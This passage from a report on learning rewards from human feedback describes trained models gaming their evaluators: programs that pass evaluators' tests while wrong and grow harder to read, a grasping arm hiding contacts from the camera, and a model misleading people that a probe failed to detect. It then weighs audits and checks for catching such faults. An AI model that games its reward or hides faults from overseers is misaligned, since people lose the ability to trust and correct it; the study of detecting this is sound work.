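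The programming task is the closest parallel to an annotator who watches only a few moments. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the official suite. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as well as another person's judgements did (0.59 against 0.63). After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests were not used in training. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on testing.

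The experiments used fairly small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward was designed to resemble human checks instead of being learned from labels. The evaluators also judged whole outputs, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether giving more detailed feedback, such as marking errors, would make them harder to fool. The lesson for a team that learns rewards from clips is that people's approval of the trained policy can rise while nothing else improves.

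### Looking for what the labels missed

*Fresh labels on the trained policy* have some experimental support. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting labels throughout training, which they had not done in their failed Pong runs, prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But fresh labels correct only mistakes that annotators can see. If the arm hides a contact from them, more labels will reinforce the learned reward's failure to penalize it.

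*A better view for some of the clips* deals with that problem. The team can add a second camera, slow playback or readings from a force sensor. The evidence comes from a single case, the grasping robot. Lang and colleagues mention the option of combining many cheap labels from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view. Comparing the two kinds of label on the same clips also shows which events the cheap ones miss.

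*Counting accepted failures* exposed the problem in the language models. A team can collect clips with a known fault, mix them into the ordinary queries, and record how often annotators reject them. Something other than the annotators, such as a sensor or a slow expert review, has to identify the faults. The team needs clips from the trained policy as well as from early versions, because training favours the faults that people miss. If annotators catch 80 of 100 early faults but only 55 of 100 later ones, the difference is about four times its standard error.

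*Audits of low-weight stretches* help show whether people saw what happened and didn't care, or never noticed it. Reviewers watch randomly chosen stretches at quarter speed and note anything that should have counted. If 2% of low-weight stretches contain a harm visible at this speed, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If each stretch lasts 1.5 seconds at normal speed, the sample takes 15 minutes to watch at quarter speed. The case for this audit rests on reasoning, not on an experimental result. Zhang and Kashima sorted heavily weighted BeamRider states by eye, which could reveal false alarms but not missed events.

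The audit can be more efficient if it concentrates on behaviour that is more common in the trained policy's runs than in the labelled clips. Suppose the arm blocks the camera's view of the hand in 1% of the clips but in 20% of the runs. The learned reward must have favoured something about that position, and if the weights there are low, the annotators' choices don't explain why. Reviewers should check such stretches first.

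Only one of these studies tried to detect faults from a network's internal activity, and the attempt failed. It used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on that activity. An earlier probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the probe did hardly better than guessing. A check that works on planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise unintentionally in training. The same caution applies to tests that use planted clips.

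If a check finds an overlooked harm, the team can show the event clearly to labelers and mention it in their instructions, or add a separate penalty based on a sensor. The team then has to repeat the checks on the retrained policy, which may cause a different harm that labelers can't see.
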